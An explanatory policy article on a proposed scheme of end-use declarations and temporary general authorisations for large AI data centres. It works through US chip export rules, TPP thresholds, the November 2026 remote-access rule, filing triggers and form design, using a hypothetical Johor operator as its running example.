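# End-use declarations and temporary export authorisations for large AI data centres

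## What the declaration and the authorisation are

An end-use declaration is a signed statement in which a company tells a public authority what a set of controlled computers will be used for, who will use them and where they will be located. A temporary general authorisation is a standing permission that any company meeting its published conditions can use, and it expires on a set date unless the authority renews it. A scheme combining the two for large AI data centres would require exporters and data-centre operators to declare the purpose of the computers, which would determine which authorisation they could use. No government runs such a scheme. Some of its parts are law, or were until recently, mostly in the United States, and others have only been proposed.

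### Export controls and AI chips

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without the government's permission. The controls relevant here cover "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act covers exports, re-exports and transfers inside a foreign country, as BIS noted in a chip rule in the Federal Register (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the US also claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology, even if those goods never enter the US.

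Some controls depend on the item, so a listed chip bound for a listed country needs permission whatever the seller knows about the buyer. Others depend on the end use, such as a missile programme, or on the end user, and many of these apply only if the exporter has "knowledge". The regulations define "knowledge" broadly, and Morgan Lewis point out that it includes "an awareness of a high probability".

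AI chips are the processors that do the calculations for training and running AI models. When BIS (2023) revised its controls on these chips, it linked them to weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, partly because AI models trained on them can help people design and use such weapons and surveillance systems. There is also a practical reason to control the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out the usual argument that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large training runs need buildings that draw a lot of electricity, a government can withhold the chips, and the operations can be counted.

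### How US law measures a chip

The measure is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate steps, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 is there because datasheets count each step as two operations. TPP is therefore the advertised trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each input. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest entry on the US list. BIS gave the examples of 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits, both of which reach that threshold. A second test, TPP divided by the area of the chip, covers smaller chips with high performance for their size.

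Nvidia's H100 shows how the sum goes, and where it can go wrong. The specifications that Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing service, publishes for its H100s give 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, the same figure as in the datasheet from NVIDIA. That number assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. BIS counts the figure without it, which is half:

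1,979 × 8 = 15,832

That is about 3.3 times the threshold. At 16 bits the H100 does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is again 15,832. At 64 bits, the precision that many scientific simulations need, it does 67 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is 67 × 64 = 4,288, which is below the threshold. BIS uses the highest value regardless of how the chip is used, so the H100 has a TPP of 15,832 even in a laboratory that runs only 64-bit simulations.

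### US chip controls since 2022

- October 2022: BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, aimed at China.
- October 2023: BIS simplified the performance tests into the TPP thresholds above and extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to many more countries. These included the US arms-embargoed countries, which the regulations call Country Group D:5 and which include China.
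- January 2025: In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS (2025) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, effective 13 January. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries than for others. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.
- May 2025: On 13 May, two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The text stayed in the code of regulations for another eighteen months. A year on, the GAO found that the announcement was itself a rule, one that BIS should have sent to Congress, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, report. On 31 May 2026 BIS (2026)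 told exporters that non-enforcement did not cover sales to companies headquartered in China or the other D:5 countries, wherever those companies operate.
- November 2026: A new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), it formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences for five more countries, among them Malaysia and Singapore, and for the first time controlled chips according to whom a data centre rents them to.

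An operator planning a three-year building project in early 2025 would have seen the governing rule issued, suspended, reinterpreted and replaced before finishing the building.

### Who stands in the chain

A chip passes through many companies before it is used. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the chip, a specialised factory makes it, and a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Hewlett Packard fits it into a rack with thousands of other parts. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some buyers deal with the designer and some with a server builder, while others buy from resellers, a fragmented group of smaller firms supplied by a few large distributors. The chips end up with the operator, the company that runs the data centre, which often rents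 them over the internet to a tenant who never takes physical possession of them.

Most of the people who answer to BIS for the sale are at the opposite end of this chain from the people who know what the chips compute. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under present US law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. (Diversion means moving chips, or access to them, to an unauthorised place, user or use.) They also may not ignore warning signs. Foreign resellers are liable too, but US officials may need another government's help to inspect their records. This is why the scheme would include questions for the operator as well as the exporter.

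### The declaration and three kinds of permission

Governments grant export permissions in three broad forms, for which EU law has the plainest names. Officials grant an individual licence to one applicant for a named transaction after reviewing the case. A global licence also goes to one exporter, but covers many shipments, often to several customers or countries. Under a general authorisation, any company that meets the government's published conditions may ship without applying for a licence.

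An application for an individual licence can already include most of what an end-use declaration would contain, as a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register shows. The rule opened case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar power. The applicant must certify, among other things, that supply in the US is sufficient, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers, and that the buyer will screen its own remote users. The applicant must also list the remote users who are in, or have a parent company in, any of eight countries, including China and Russia. An independent American laboratory must test the goods before export.

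US general authorisations require much less. Most are called licence exceptions, though the October 2023 rule also added a "temporary general license" that expired at the start of 2026.

Buyers already routinely sign end-use statements for sellers. Morgan Lewis advise data centres that these statements are still necessary but may not be enough where other signs point to a violation. The declaration in this scheme would differ in that it would go to the authority and determine which permission applies. Like any signed form, it could be false. *5G CATS* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business, on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers had reached China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork.

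### The scheme in sequence

The steps below are an illustration, pieced together from rules and proposals that exist separately.

1. File. The exporter or operator declares the workload type (training a model, running one for users, scientific simulation), the end user's sector, the location, and any work in a sensitive domain such as weapons or surveillance.
2. Check. The authority, or an auditor it has approved, compares the declaration with company records and shipping papers.
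3. Assign a tier. The deployment joins a risk tier, a class of deployments that share the same conditions. The riskiest drop out here and need an individual licence.
4. Use a code. Each tier has an authorisation code, which the exporter enters on the customs filing to show which permission it relies on.
5. Report. The operator tells the authority about new tenants, moved chips and changed uses.
6. Renew or lapse. On the set date the permission ends, unless the authority renews it.

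In a hypothetical case, an operator declares 2,000 H100s for weather forecasting and receives a code that is valid for eighteen months. In month ten the forecasting business shrinks, and the operator wants to rent half the chips to a company that trains language models. The chips have not moved and the owner is the same, so a rule about destinations would not apply. Under the scheme, the operator would have to file again and might be placed in a different tier.

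### Why anyone would want it

The weather case illustrates the main argument. Controls written around shipment and destination do not track a chip once it has arrived somewhere lawful. BIS (2026) acknowledged this problem for remote customers when it announced the November 2026 rule, saying the purpose was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. But the new control depends on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing it gets. Older end-use rules cover what the customer computes, and these mostly depend on what the exporter knows. Ansari argues that chip controls assume somebody can verify the end use after the sale but provide no means of doing so. A declaration would not provide one either, but it would give officials a specific claim to test and identify who had signed it.

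Individual licences are also a burden, because a large data centre is built in phases, with deliveries over months or years, and case-by-case review can require a new application for each delivery. BIS made this argument in 2024, when it created an authorisation for data centres it had vetted in advance. It reasoned that exporters could ship under one general authorisation instead of several individual licences (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

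Simply exempting low-risk cases would collect very little information. In the Federal Register, BIS estimates that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes, a submission under a licence exception 5, and an electronic export filing 3. These are averages over every kind of goods, and the H200 certifications take longer than half an hour, but the ratio suggests how much less information an exception collects. Five minutes is enough to name the parties and the goods, but hardly enough to explain what a cluster of ten thousand chips is for. The scheme aims for something between an exemption and a full licence, and it is worth having only if the answers are informative and someone checks them.

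### Where the idea comes from

No known proposal sets out the whole scheme, which has no identifiable author, and its parts have separate histories. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies check their customers' identity, as banks do. Heim and Egan's comment *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* added that providers can already monitor and limit each customer's computing through ordinary billing. In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring developers of powerful models and owners of large clusters to report to it (Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced*, 2024), but the proposal rested on an executive order that the next administration revoked four months later.

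The closest precedent was Artificial Intelligence Authorization, a licence exception in the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final recipient of the chips, in the US or a favoured country, certified that it would respect certain limits on use and transfer, and the exporter could then ship without a licence of its own. The certification gave exporters the same general permission whatever the recipient's workload, and it never had to be renewed. The exception existed on paper for a few months, and BIS stopped enforcing the rule before most of it applied to anyone.

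A US draft, reported by the trade publication Capacity in March 2026, sorted buyers into tiers by the size of their purchase. Purchases of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a fairly light review. Builders of larger clusters would have needed clearance before applying for a licence, and might have had to disclose their business models and accept site visits. The purpose of the computers was something to disclose, but it did not determine the tier.

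All these documents are American, so a response to a consultation in the EU, the UK, India or elsewhere in Asia may have combined these elements first. In the US, the 2018 Act lets BIS require "licenses or other authorizations" for controlled goods and issue such rules without first asking for comment, so much of the scheme could probably be introduced by regulation, without a new law from Congress.

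## Deciding which data centres must file

A declaration scheme needs a threshold to determine which data centres must file. Its drafters must choose what to measure, what unit to total it over, how high to set the threshold and who signs. The closest equivalent now in force is section 744.24 of the US export regulations, introduced by the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026. Exceeding its threshold triggers a licence requirement rather than a declaration, but its drafters (the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to BIS) had to make the same choices.

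A hypothetical operator in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, runs one data centre with 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, all of which it bought lawfully before the new rule. At 15,832 TPP each, the chips total about 64.8 million TPP. The operator rents 15% of them (614 chips, or 9.7 million TPP) to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, and other customers use the rest. The setting is realistic. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that giant data centres in Johor and elsewhere in Malaysia have become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies.

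### What to measure

Counting chips is the simplest way to decide which data centres must file. An inspector can do it with a list of serial numbers, and the US draft of March 2026 sorted buyers by chip count. But a thousand new chips may do several times as much computation as a thousand old ones, so a count means little unless the rule also specifies the chip model.

TPP puts different chips on one scale, which is why most US thresholds use it. It measures only peak arithmetic speed, not memory or the network between chips. A tenant with 800 H100s wired together for training therefore has the same TPP as a tenant with 800 scattered around the building and used to answer customer-service questions. TPP is also a rate, so on its own it does not distinguish renting those chips for an afternoon from renting them for a year.

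An advantage of power is that outsiders can measure it, since the electricity company meters the building. Nvidia's datasheet gives the server version of the H100 a maximum draw of 700 watts, so the Johor chips could draw about 2.9 megawatts before cooling. Analysts often count chips by their power. For example, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. But converting power into computing capacity requires knowing which chips were used, and a building's meter also includes the power used by cooling and ordinary servers.

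Customs offices already record the value of imports, and Nanos and colleagues use this data to look for AI servers in trade statistics. In the server trade they examined through Indonesia and Malaysia, the price works out at $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which they think is too high for ordinary machines. But prices move with shortages, and a dishonest importer can write any figure on an invoice. Power and price work better as checks on a declared TPP figure than as the trigger for filing.

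### Over what unit to add it up

A per-shipment threshold is easy to apply because the number is on the paperwork. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had one. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, BIS had to receive a certification before the first export if the chips intended for the shipment exceeded 253,000,000 TPP in total.

The same rule included a yearly allowance for small buyers. Exporters could send one recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year without a licence, in any number of shipments, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. Because the limit applied to the yearly total, splitting an order did not get around it, but a buyer could take a full allowance of 1,699 H100s in December and another in January. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI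 Diffusion* (2025) notes that the recipient was the entity that owned the chips. Two sister companies that each owned chips could therefore arguably have claimed an allowance each.

Neither unit works well for the Johor operator's tenant, who buys nothing. For a rental, the natural unit is the place where the computing happens. Section 744.24 starts from the single data centre and then adds up "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites connected so that they run as one system, passing work between them and keeping copies of the same data. The connection can be digital, so two sites a thousand kilometres apart might count as linked, while two unrelated halls on the same campus might not. It could be hard to say where the unit ends for a large cloud company, whose sites routinely back one another up.

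The widest unit is the corporate group. Section 744.24 applies this unit to the customer, based on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A scheme could also apply it to the operator and add up every site the group runs, whether or not the sites are linked. This is cruder, but the operator's lawyers can work out the total from a company chart without consulting network engineers.

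### How the US rule of November 2026 works

For years, renting out computing power was not an export under US law. BIS took that position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. The new rule restricts such rentals but still allows some, because it controls the chips and how the data centre uses them.

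BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the sender has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The companies are those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a US arms-embargoed country such as China. Officials review applications case by case. The control covers the main listed chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

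Several parts of this matter for anyone designing a declaration.

The Johor tenant's place of registration does not matter, because its parent is Chinese. Using a reseller does not avoid the control either, because the control covers indirect access. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

The knowledge test applies at the time of the transaction. An exporter that sold chips to the Johor operator last year, with no sign of a Chinese tenant, is not in breach if one appears later.

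Under the rule, a licence requirement can arise long after delivery if the data centre starts providing more than the threshold amount to these companies. US export law can treat a change in an item's use as a "transfer" within the country, even if the item doesn't move. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies whether or not the current holder of the chips took part in the original sale.

Foreign-made goods normally fall outside US export law if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value, an allowance lawyers call *de minimis*. Section 744.24 has no such allowance. If anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of the prohibited use, a covered American chip remains controlled after a foreign factory builds it into a server. This does not mean that renting out a single chip requires a licence, because the allowance concerns the American share of a product and the 12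 million threshold still applies.

The requirement does not apply to the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. This is the only case in which the type of workload decides whether the control applies, so someone has to state what the chips are doing before the exclusion can be used. A tenant that trains language models and also runs an online shop would need a way to divide its chips between the two.

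Now suppose the Johor tenant asks for more chips, and the operator raises its share from 15% to 20%. The tenant would then have 819 chips, or about 13.0 million TPP. The operator crosses the threshold at the 758th chip, when the tenant has 18.5% of the building's chips. It does so without buying or moving any chips, and the exporter may never hear about it. A trigger based on shipments would have applied only on delivery, but under section 744.24 the operator needs a licence before it signs the larger contract.

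It is less clear whether the shares of unrelated Chinese tenants are added together. BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one sentence of its explanation and for "companies" in others, and Morrison Foerster uses the plural. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 10% of the Johor chips, the operator would exceed the threshold if their shares were combined but would be well under it if they were counted separately. The firm lists the threshold and how shares are counted among the points that industry should raise in comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. A declaration form could settle this by asking for both the combined and individual shares.

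The licence requirement also does not cover chip sales to data centres in the US, because it applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. However, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes it as applying to any data centre, anywhere. Nanos and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the US and use them from abroad. A scheme meant to record what large clusters are for, wherever they are, would have to cover operating a data centre as well as shipping chips.

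### How high to set the level

The US thresholds differ by a factor of more than 50,000, partly because they measure different things. The table converts each into H100s.

| Level in TPP | What it applies to | Status | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | One chip | In force | 1 |
| More than 12,000,000 | Computing provided to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau | In force | 758 |
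| Up to 26,900,000 | A recipient's yearly allowance without a licence | Rescinded | 1,699 |
| More than 253,000,000 | A shipment for which BIS had to receive a certification first | Rescinded | 15,981 |

The Johor data centre has 4,096 chips, about a quarter of the old certification level. It could have been built up from yearly allowances over three calendar years.

At 8 bits, 12 million TPP is a peak of 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second. A tenant that kept its chips busy at 40% of that peak (an assumed figure) would need a little over five years to perform 10^26 operations. In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring developers to report training runs of that size. A tenant just under the threshold therefore could not realistically train one of the largest models from scratch, but it could adapt an existing model, train a smaller one or run a large one for many users. BIS says it aims to prevent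 the use of chips at a level suitable for "training or running" advanced models, and the threshold makes more sense for running them than for training them.

There is a good case for requiring declarations from data centres well below the licensing threshold, because a licence requirement can stop a deal, while a declaration takes some staff time and gives officials information.

### Who signs

The exporter knows which chips it sold, how many, and the delivery address, while the operator knows the tenants. Under US law, the exporter is responsible for the licence at the time of the sale. If the use later changes, that responsibility falls to the owner, the operator "or other party making the transfer", which could mean any of several parties. If a finance company owns the Johor chips and leases them to the operator, that company may not know who the tenants are.

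Other US rules rely on the exporter even for facts about the operator. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, the exporter certifies that the buyer will screen its remote users. Under the November rule, American-headquartered buyers in five countries with a high risk of diversion avoid a licence only if someone files reports, which Stan says are monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter or whoever else sends the chips must file them. Relying on the exporter appeals to officials because it often has an office and assets within their reach, while the operator may have neither. But the exporter's statements about the operator's customers are only as reliable as the information the operator gave it.

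The exporter and the operator should both sign the declaration, each for what it can know. The exporter would sign for the chips and the address, and the operator for the uses and the tenants. Only the operator would have to file again when a tenant grows. If an operator abroad refuses, the authority may be unable to fine it but can withhold the next shipment of chips, which is a serious threat to a growing data centre.

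Installed capacity, not "knowledge", should trigger the duty to file, because an operator can hardly claim not to know how many chips it has. A knowledge test gives sellers some reason not to ask questions, even though the law forbids them to ignore warning signs. It can also frighten them away from lawful business. Nanos and colleagues relay a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt all AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, though the new licence requirement for those countries and the smuggling scandal probably had as much to do with that as the knowledge test did.

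### Orders split below the line

Suppose a scheme required a declaration for any shipment above 12 million TPP. The Johor operator could buy its 4,096 chips in six orders of at most 683 chips, each order totalling about 10.8 million TPP, and never file. It could also split the purchase among six subsidiaries or spread the orders over time.

The remedy for split purchases is to add up everything that reaches one corporate group over a rolling twelve months. The rolling period catches orders split across the New Year, and grouping buyers by ultimate parent catches orders split among sister companies. No rule on adding up can prevent a buyer from using a front company with no visible link to it.

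Rentals are harder to add up. The Chinese parent could rent 9.7 million TPP in Johor and the same again from an unrelated operator whose network is not connected to the first. Its total would be 19.4 million, but neither operator would be above 12 million, and neither could know about the other's contract. Only an authority that receives both figures can add them, and it will receive them only if operators must report customers well below the licensing threshold. A quarter of the threshold, 3 million TPP or 190 H100s, would be one reasonable level. A customer could still exceed 12 million unreported by renting from five or more operators, but each extra contract adds cost, and work spread over separate sites is less useful for training a single large model.

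### Thresholds that faster chips overtake

A fixed TPP threshold corresponds to fewer chips every time the chips improve. If a chip had twice the H100's TPP, 379 would be enough to cross the 12 million line, and if it had four times the TPP, 190 would be enough. If the Johor operator replaced the tenant's 614 chips with the same number of chips with twice the TPP, the tenant's total would rise from 9.7 million to 19.4 million with no change in its share of the building. A threshold set in chips has the opposite problem, since a thousand chips provide more computing power with each generation but still count as a thousand.

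One remedy is to make the threshold relative. The H200 rule ties its cap on shipments to China and Macau to US sales, and a filing threshold could similarly be a fixed fraction of the largest known cluster. But danger does not necessarily depend on the size of the largest cluster. If a certain amount of computing is enough to run a model that helps design a weapon, it is still enough after somebody else builds a data centre ten times larger. Better software may even justify a lower threshold, because it lets the same chips do more.

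A simpler remedy is a fixed threshold with an expiry date. Officials would have to review the chips on sale and what models of each size can do, then either justify keeping the threshold or publish a new one. An annual review would be frequent enough to keep up with new chips while giving operators a stable figure to plan around. Existing contracts would need some protection, because a new threshold could otherwise suddenly require an operator to file.

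### Small filers

A university department with 64 H100s has a combined TPP of about 1 million. Each chip is above the 4,800 level, so a scheme that required a declaration wherever a listed chip goes would cover the department. Filling in the form might take half an hour, but keeping it up to date as research groups come and go would take longer. Officials would also have to read thousands of forms to find the few that matter.

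The obvious answer is a floor below which data centres need not file. The 2025 allowance was a floor, covering amounts that, in Kelley Drye's summary, "do not present significant national security risks". It looks generous beside the new rule, since it let a recipient acquire 1,699 H100s a year, while renting 758 to Chinese customers now requires a licence. The two don't really conflict, because the allowance applied to buyers the US was willing to supply and the new rule applies to customers it was not. But the difference suggests that a single floor for everybody would be a mistake.

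A minimum size for filing would also exempt small data centres that do dangerous work. Sixty-four chips in a missile laboratory deserve more attention than four thousand used for shopping recommendations. Declared work in a sensitive domain should therefore require filing at any size. The older US end-use controls on missiles and weapons of mass destruction already apply without a minimum.

For example, an operator could have to file once the chips its corporate group runs together exceed 12 million TPP, and again whenever a customer group from an arms-embargoed country or Macau passes 3 million TPP. The university would not file unless it did sensitive work. The Johor operator would file when it installed its 758th chip, before the Chinese tenant arrived, and again when the tenant took its 190th. The authority would then already have the tenant's name, parent and current share when the tenant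 asked to go from 15% to 20%.

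## Choosing the questions on the form

The drafters can borrow many of the questions they need to put to the Johor operator once it has passed the filing threshold. Malaysia has had a form for AI chips since 2025, American exporters of one class of chip must sign a detailed certificate, and Avellar and Grunewald have listed what a seller should learn about a buyer. These documents cover the parties and the goods quite well, but they are weak on what the chips will compute.

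### Malaysia's form

Malaysia introduced its form on 14 July 2025 under a clause of its Strategic Trade Act that lets officials control goods that aren't on the ordinary list. The trade ministry (MITI) explains the procedure in its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* (2025). Anyone planning to export a powerful AI chip from Malaysia, or to route one through it, must email the form at least 30 days ahead. Officials then tell the applicant whether the shipment needs a permit. The main test is whether the chip's total processing performance (TPP), calculated with the same formula as in US law, is 4,800 or more. Applicants who cannot tell whether a chip meets the tests must also send the form.

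| Part of the form | What the applicant enters |
|---|---|
| A. Applicant | Name, registration number, address, website, and a contact person's name, job title, phone number and email |
| B. Chips | Model, manufacturer and its location, country of origin, quantity, control-list code, any re-export permission from the country of origin, and "Intended Use" (commercial, military, data centre or other) |
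| C. End user | Name, country and address; whether it is a military or defence body (yes, no or unknown); whether it has been sanctioned or flagged (yes or no); whether verification documents are attached |
| D. End use | Commercial, research, military or other, with a space for a description |
| E. Shipment | Export, transit or transhipment; origin, ports, final destination, dates, carrier and tracking number |
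| F. Declaration | A signature confirming that the answers are true to the best of the signer's knowledge |

A final part is for the officials' own notes.

Parts B and D both contain a question about use, but with different boxes. A drug company's research cluster is commercial, used for research and a data centre, so three honest applicants could describe it in three ways. Only the "military" box gives an official clear information. For everything else, officials depend on the free-text description, which they cannot easily sort or compare.

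The form has no field for the end user's parent company, so a Chinese-owned subsidiary in a third country would appear only under its own name and address. It also has no field for remote users. MITI tells companies to watch for an unusually high number of chips going to a data centre "without clear purpose", but applicants never have to explain why their purpose requires a particular number of chips.

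The larger gap is that the form covers only chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, so the Johor operator, whose chips arrived and stayed, would never fill it in.

The option to answer "unknown" to the military question is worth keeping, because it is better than forcing applicants to guess, provided that officials follow up on it. So are the penalties, which give applicants a reason to check their answers. A company that breaks the underlying rule can be fined up to 10 million ringgit even if it did so unknowingly, and up to 20 million if it did so knowingly.

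### What American exporters certify

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips has more demanding questions. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, bound for China or Macau. An exporter gets a case-by-case review if they supply the certificate, and otherwise faces a presumption of denial.

Several of the nine items concern American supply and laboratory testing. In the items on use, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the applicant to:

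- confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no prohibited party will get remote access
- pass on a description of how the buyer checks its own customers
- list the remote users from eight countries
- verify, if the buyer rents out computing, that neither it nor its customers will transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission
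- describe the buyer's physical security.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on other chips. The question about weights is unusual because it covers what the computing produces. A Chinese weapons institute does not need access to a data centre if a tenant can send it the trained model on a disk.

An applicant could still complete all nine items without revealing whether the chips will train a language model or forecast rainfall, because the rule has no question about the split between workloads or the user's sector. BIS expected only about 100 extra applications a year, few enough for officials to ask follow-up questions. But under a general authorisation nobody reviews each case beforehand, so the form has to collect the important facts the first time.

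Applicants for the pre-vetted data-centre status that BIS created in 2024 also had to provide a lot of information, covering physical security, staff access, cybersecurity, network design, suppliers and compliance training, according to Export Compliance Daily. BIS could learn from the answers whether an operator could keep intruders out, but not much about what its legitimate customers were doing. Better questions may exist but not be public, since Morgan Lewis reports that the current administration has attached customer-checking requirements to individual deals and agreements with other governments.

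### The customer file that Avellar and Grunewald propose

For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters collect the customer's legal name, registration number and address, its owners and subsidiaries, and the names of its directors, top executives and large shareholders. Exporters would also record the location of the computers and the intended end use, such as training AI models, cloud services or data analytics, and obtain a certificate ruling out military use and use in weapons of mass destruction.

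They also propose a separate end-use declaration, in which the customer states its line of business, intended workloads and deployment regions and acknowledges the prohibited uses. This is the closest published outline of the form the scheme needs. But it does not define the workloads or cover how much computing each will take, and "cloud services" describes a way of selling computing, which could involve any workload.

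### Workload type

The categories below are an illustration. Each covers a kind of computing that officials might reasonably treat differently.

| Workload type | What belongs in it | What the answer would change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Any job that changes a model's weights, including fine-tuning, and any job that produces data for that purpose | The operator must also state the size of its largest training job |
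| Running a model | Answering requests from people or software without changing the weights | Nothing by itself; the standard conditions apply |
| Commercial recommender system | Suggesting products or posts to customers | Under the US rule of November 2026, the remote-access licence requirement does not apply |
| Simulation and other computing | Weather, engineering, chemistry, data analysis | The operator must say what it is simulating |
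| Unassigned | Capacity with no agreed use | The operator must file again before using it |

"Running a model" stays on the list, although it changes nothing, because the shares have to add up to 100%. Without that option, an operator could leave half the data centre out of the answer.

Training and fine-tuning are hard to separate on a legal form because both consist of the same steps. Many people in AI use "training" for building a model from scratch and "fine-tuning" for adjusting an existing one with a smaller dataset. BIS (2025), in a policy statement on AI training, defined training as feeding a model large quantities of data while using optimisation algorithms to assess and improve its output. Most fine-tuning fits that definition. If the form had separate boxes and only "training" led to further questions, a company could continue training an existing model for six months and avoid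 those questions by calling the work fine-tuning.

Running a model is also hard to distinguish from training one by total operations alone. By a common rule of thumb, a model with N weights needs about 2N operations to process each token (a word or piece of a word) and about 6N to train on one. Running a model on 9 trillion tokens therefore takes about as many operations as training it on 3 trillion.

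Some jobs involve both training a model and running one. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts. Generating the attempts can take most of the chip time, and at that stage the chips are only running a model. A company may also run one model for weeks to generate text for training another.

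The simplest rule is to count a job as training if its output will be used to change any model's weights. Companies will still disagree about some cases, such as a chatbot whose conversations the developer keeps and trains on a year later. The form could treat that as running a model unless the developer already planned the training when it filed.

A single training category puts a hospital that adapts a small model to read X-rays beside a company building one of the world's largest models. The size of the largest job separates them. Avellar and Grunewald give a formula that cloud companies could use:

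operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer in Johor plans to use 512 H100s for 30 days, at 40% of their 8-bit peak:

1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 512 ≈ 1.05 × 10^24

That is about a hundredth of the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations that BIS proposed in 2024. The operator would give the figure, and a job above a published limit would need an individual licence.

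#### How to state the shares

Operators could state each workload as a percentage of capacity or in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. Percentages are easy to read but, unlike chip-hours, don't show the scale of a workload. For example, 20% of a university cluster may be a dozen chips. The Johor data centre's 4,096 chips, each available for 8,760 hours a year, provide about 35.9 million chip-hours.

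Neither figure is enough for section 744.24 of the US regulations, because an annual total doesn't show the peak. A tenant that rents 614 chips all year and one that rents 1,228 chips for six months each use 15% of the year's chip-hours. The first never has more than 9.7 million TPP, while the second has 19.4 million for half the year, which is above the 12 million threshold. Avellar and Grunewald also distinguish the work a customer has done over a period from the capacity it has at a given moment. The form should therefore ask for chip-hours by workload and for the most chips that any one customer group will hold at once.

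#### The same work for different ends

Workload type indicates how much computing a job needs and what kind, but it is weak evidence of whether the job is harmful. People can use the same image-recognition model to count diseased plants or to track protesters. A company can run a language model to answer customers or to write thousands of fraudulent messages, and the computation is nearly identical in both cases.

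US policy already depends on both the workload and its purpose. Under the 2025 statement, a supplier may need a licence to provide chips that will be used to train models for a Chinese company if it has "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a model for a Chinese retailer does not meet that condition without such knowledge.

The recommender exclusion is the exception, and it is a little awkward because the Bureau of Industry and Security names "weaponized disinformation" among the threats behind the November rule, yet excludes the systems that decide which posts social media users see. The Bureau may have excluded them because they do not write disinformation, though they can spread it. The exclusion also gives applicants a reason to mislabel other systems as recommenders, so the form should ask which shop or service the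 recommender supports.

### Sector of the end user

Governments already sort companies by industry for statistics, and the form could reuse their codes. The United Nations maintains an international list called ISIC, and many countries have their own versions. A code is easy to copy from a company registry, and an official can compare it with the declared workload to spot mismatches, such as a shoe retailer planning a very large training run.

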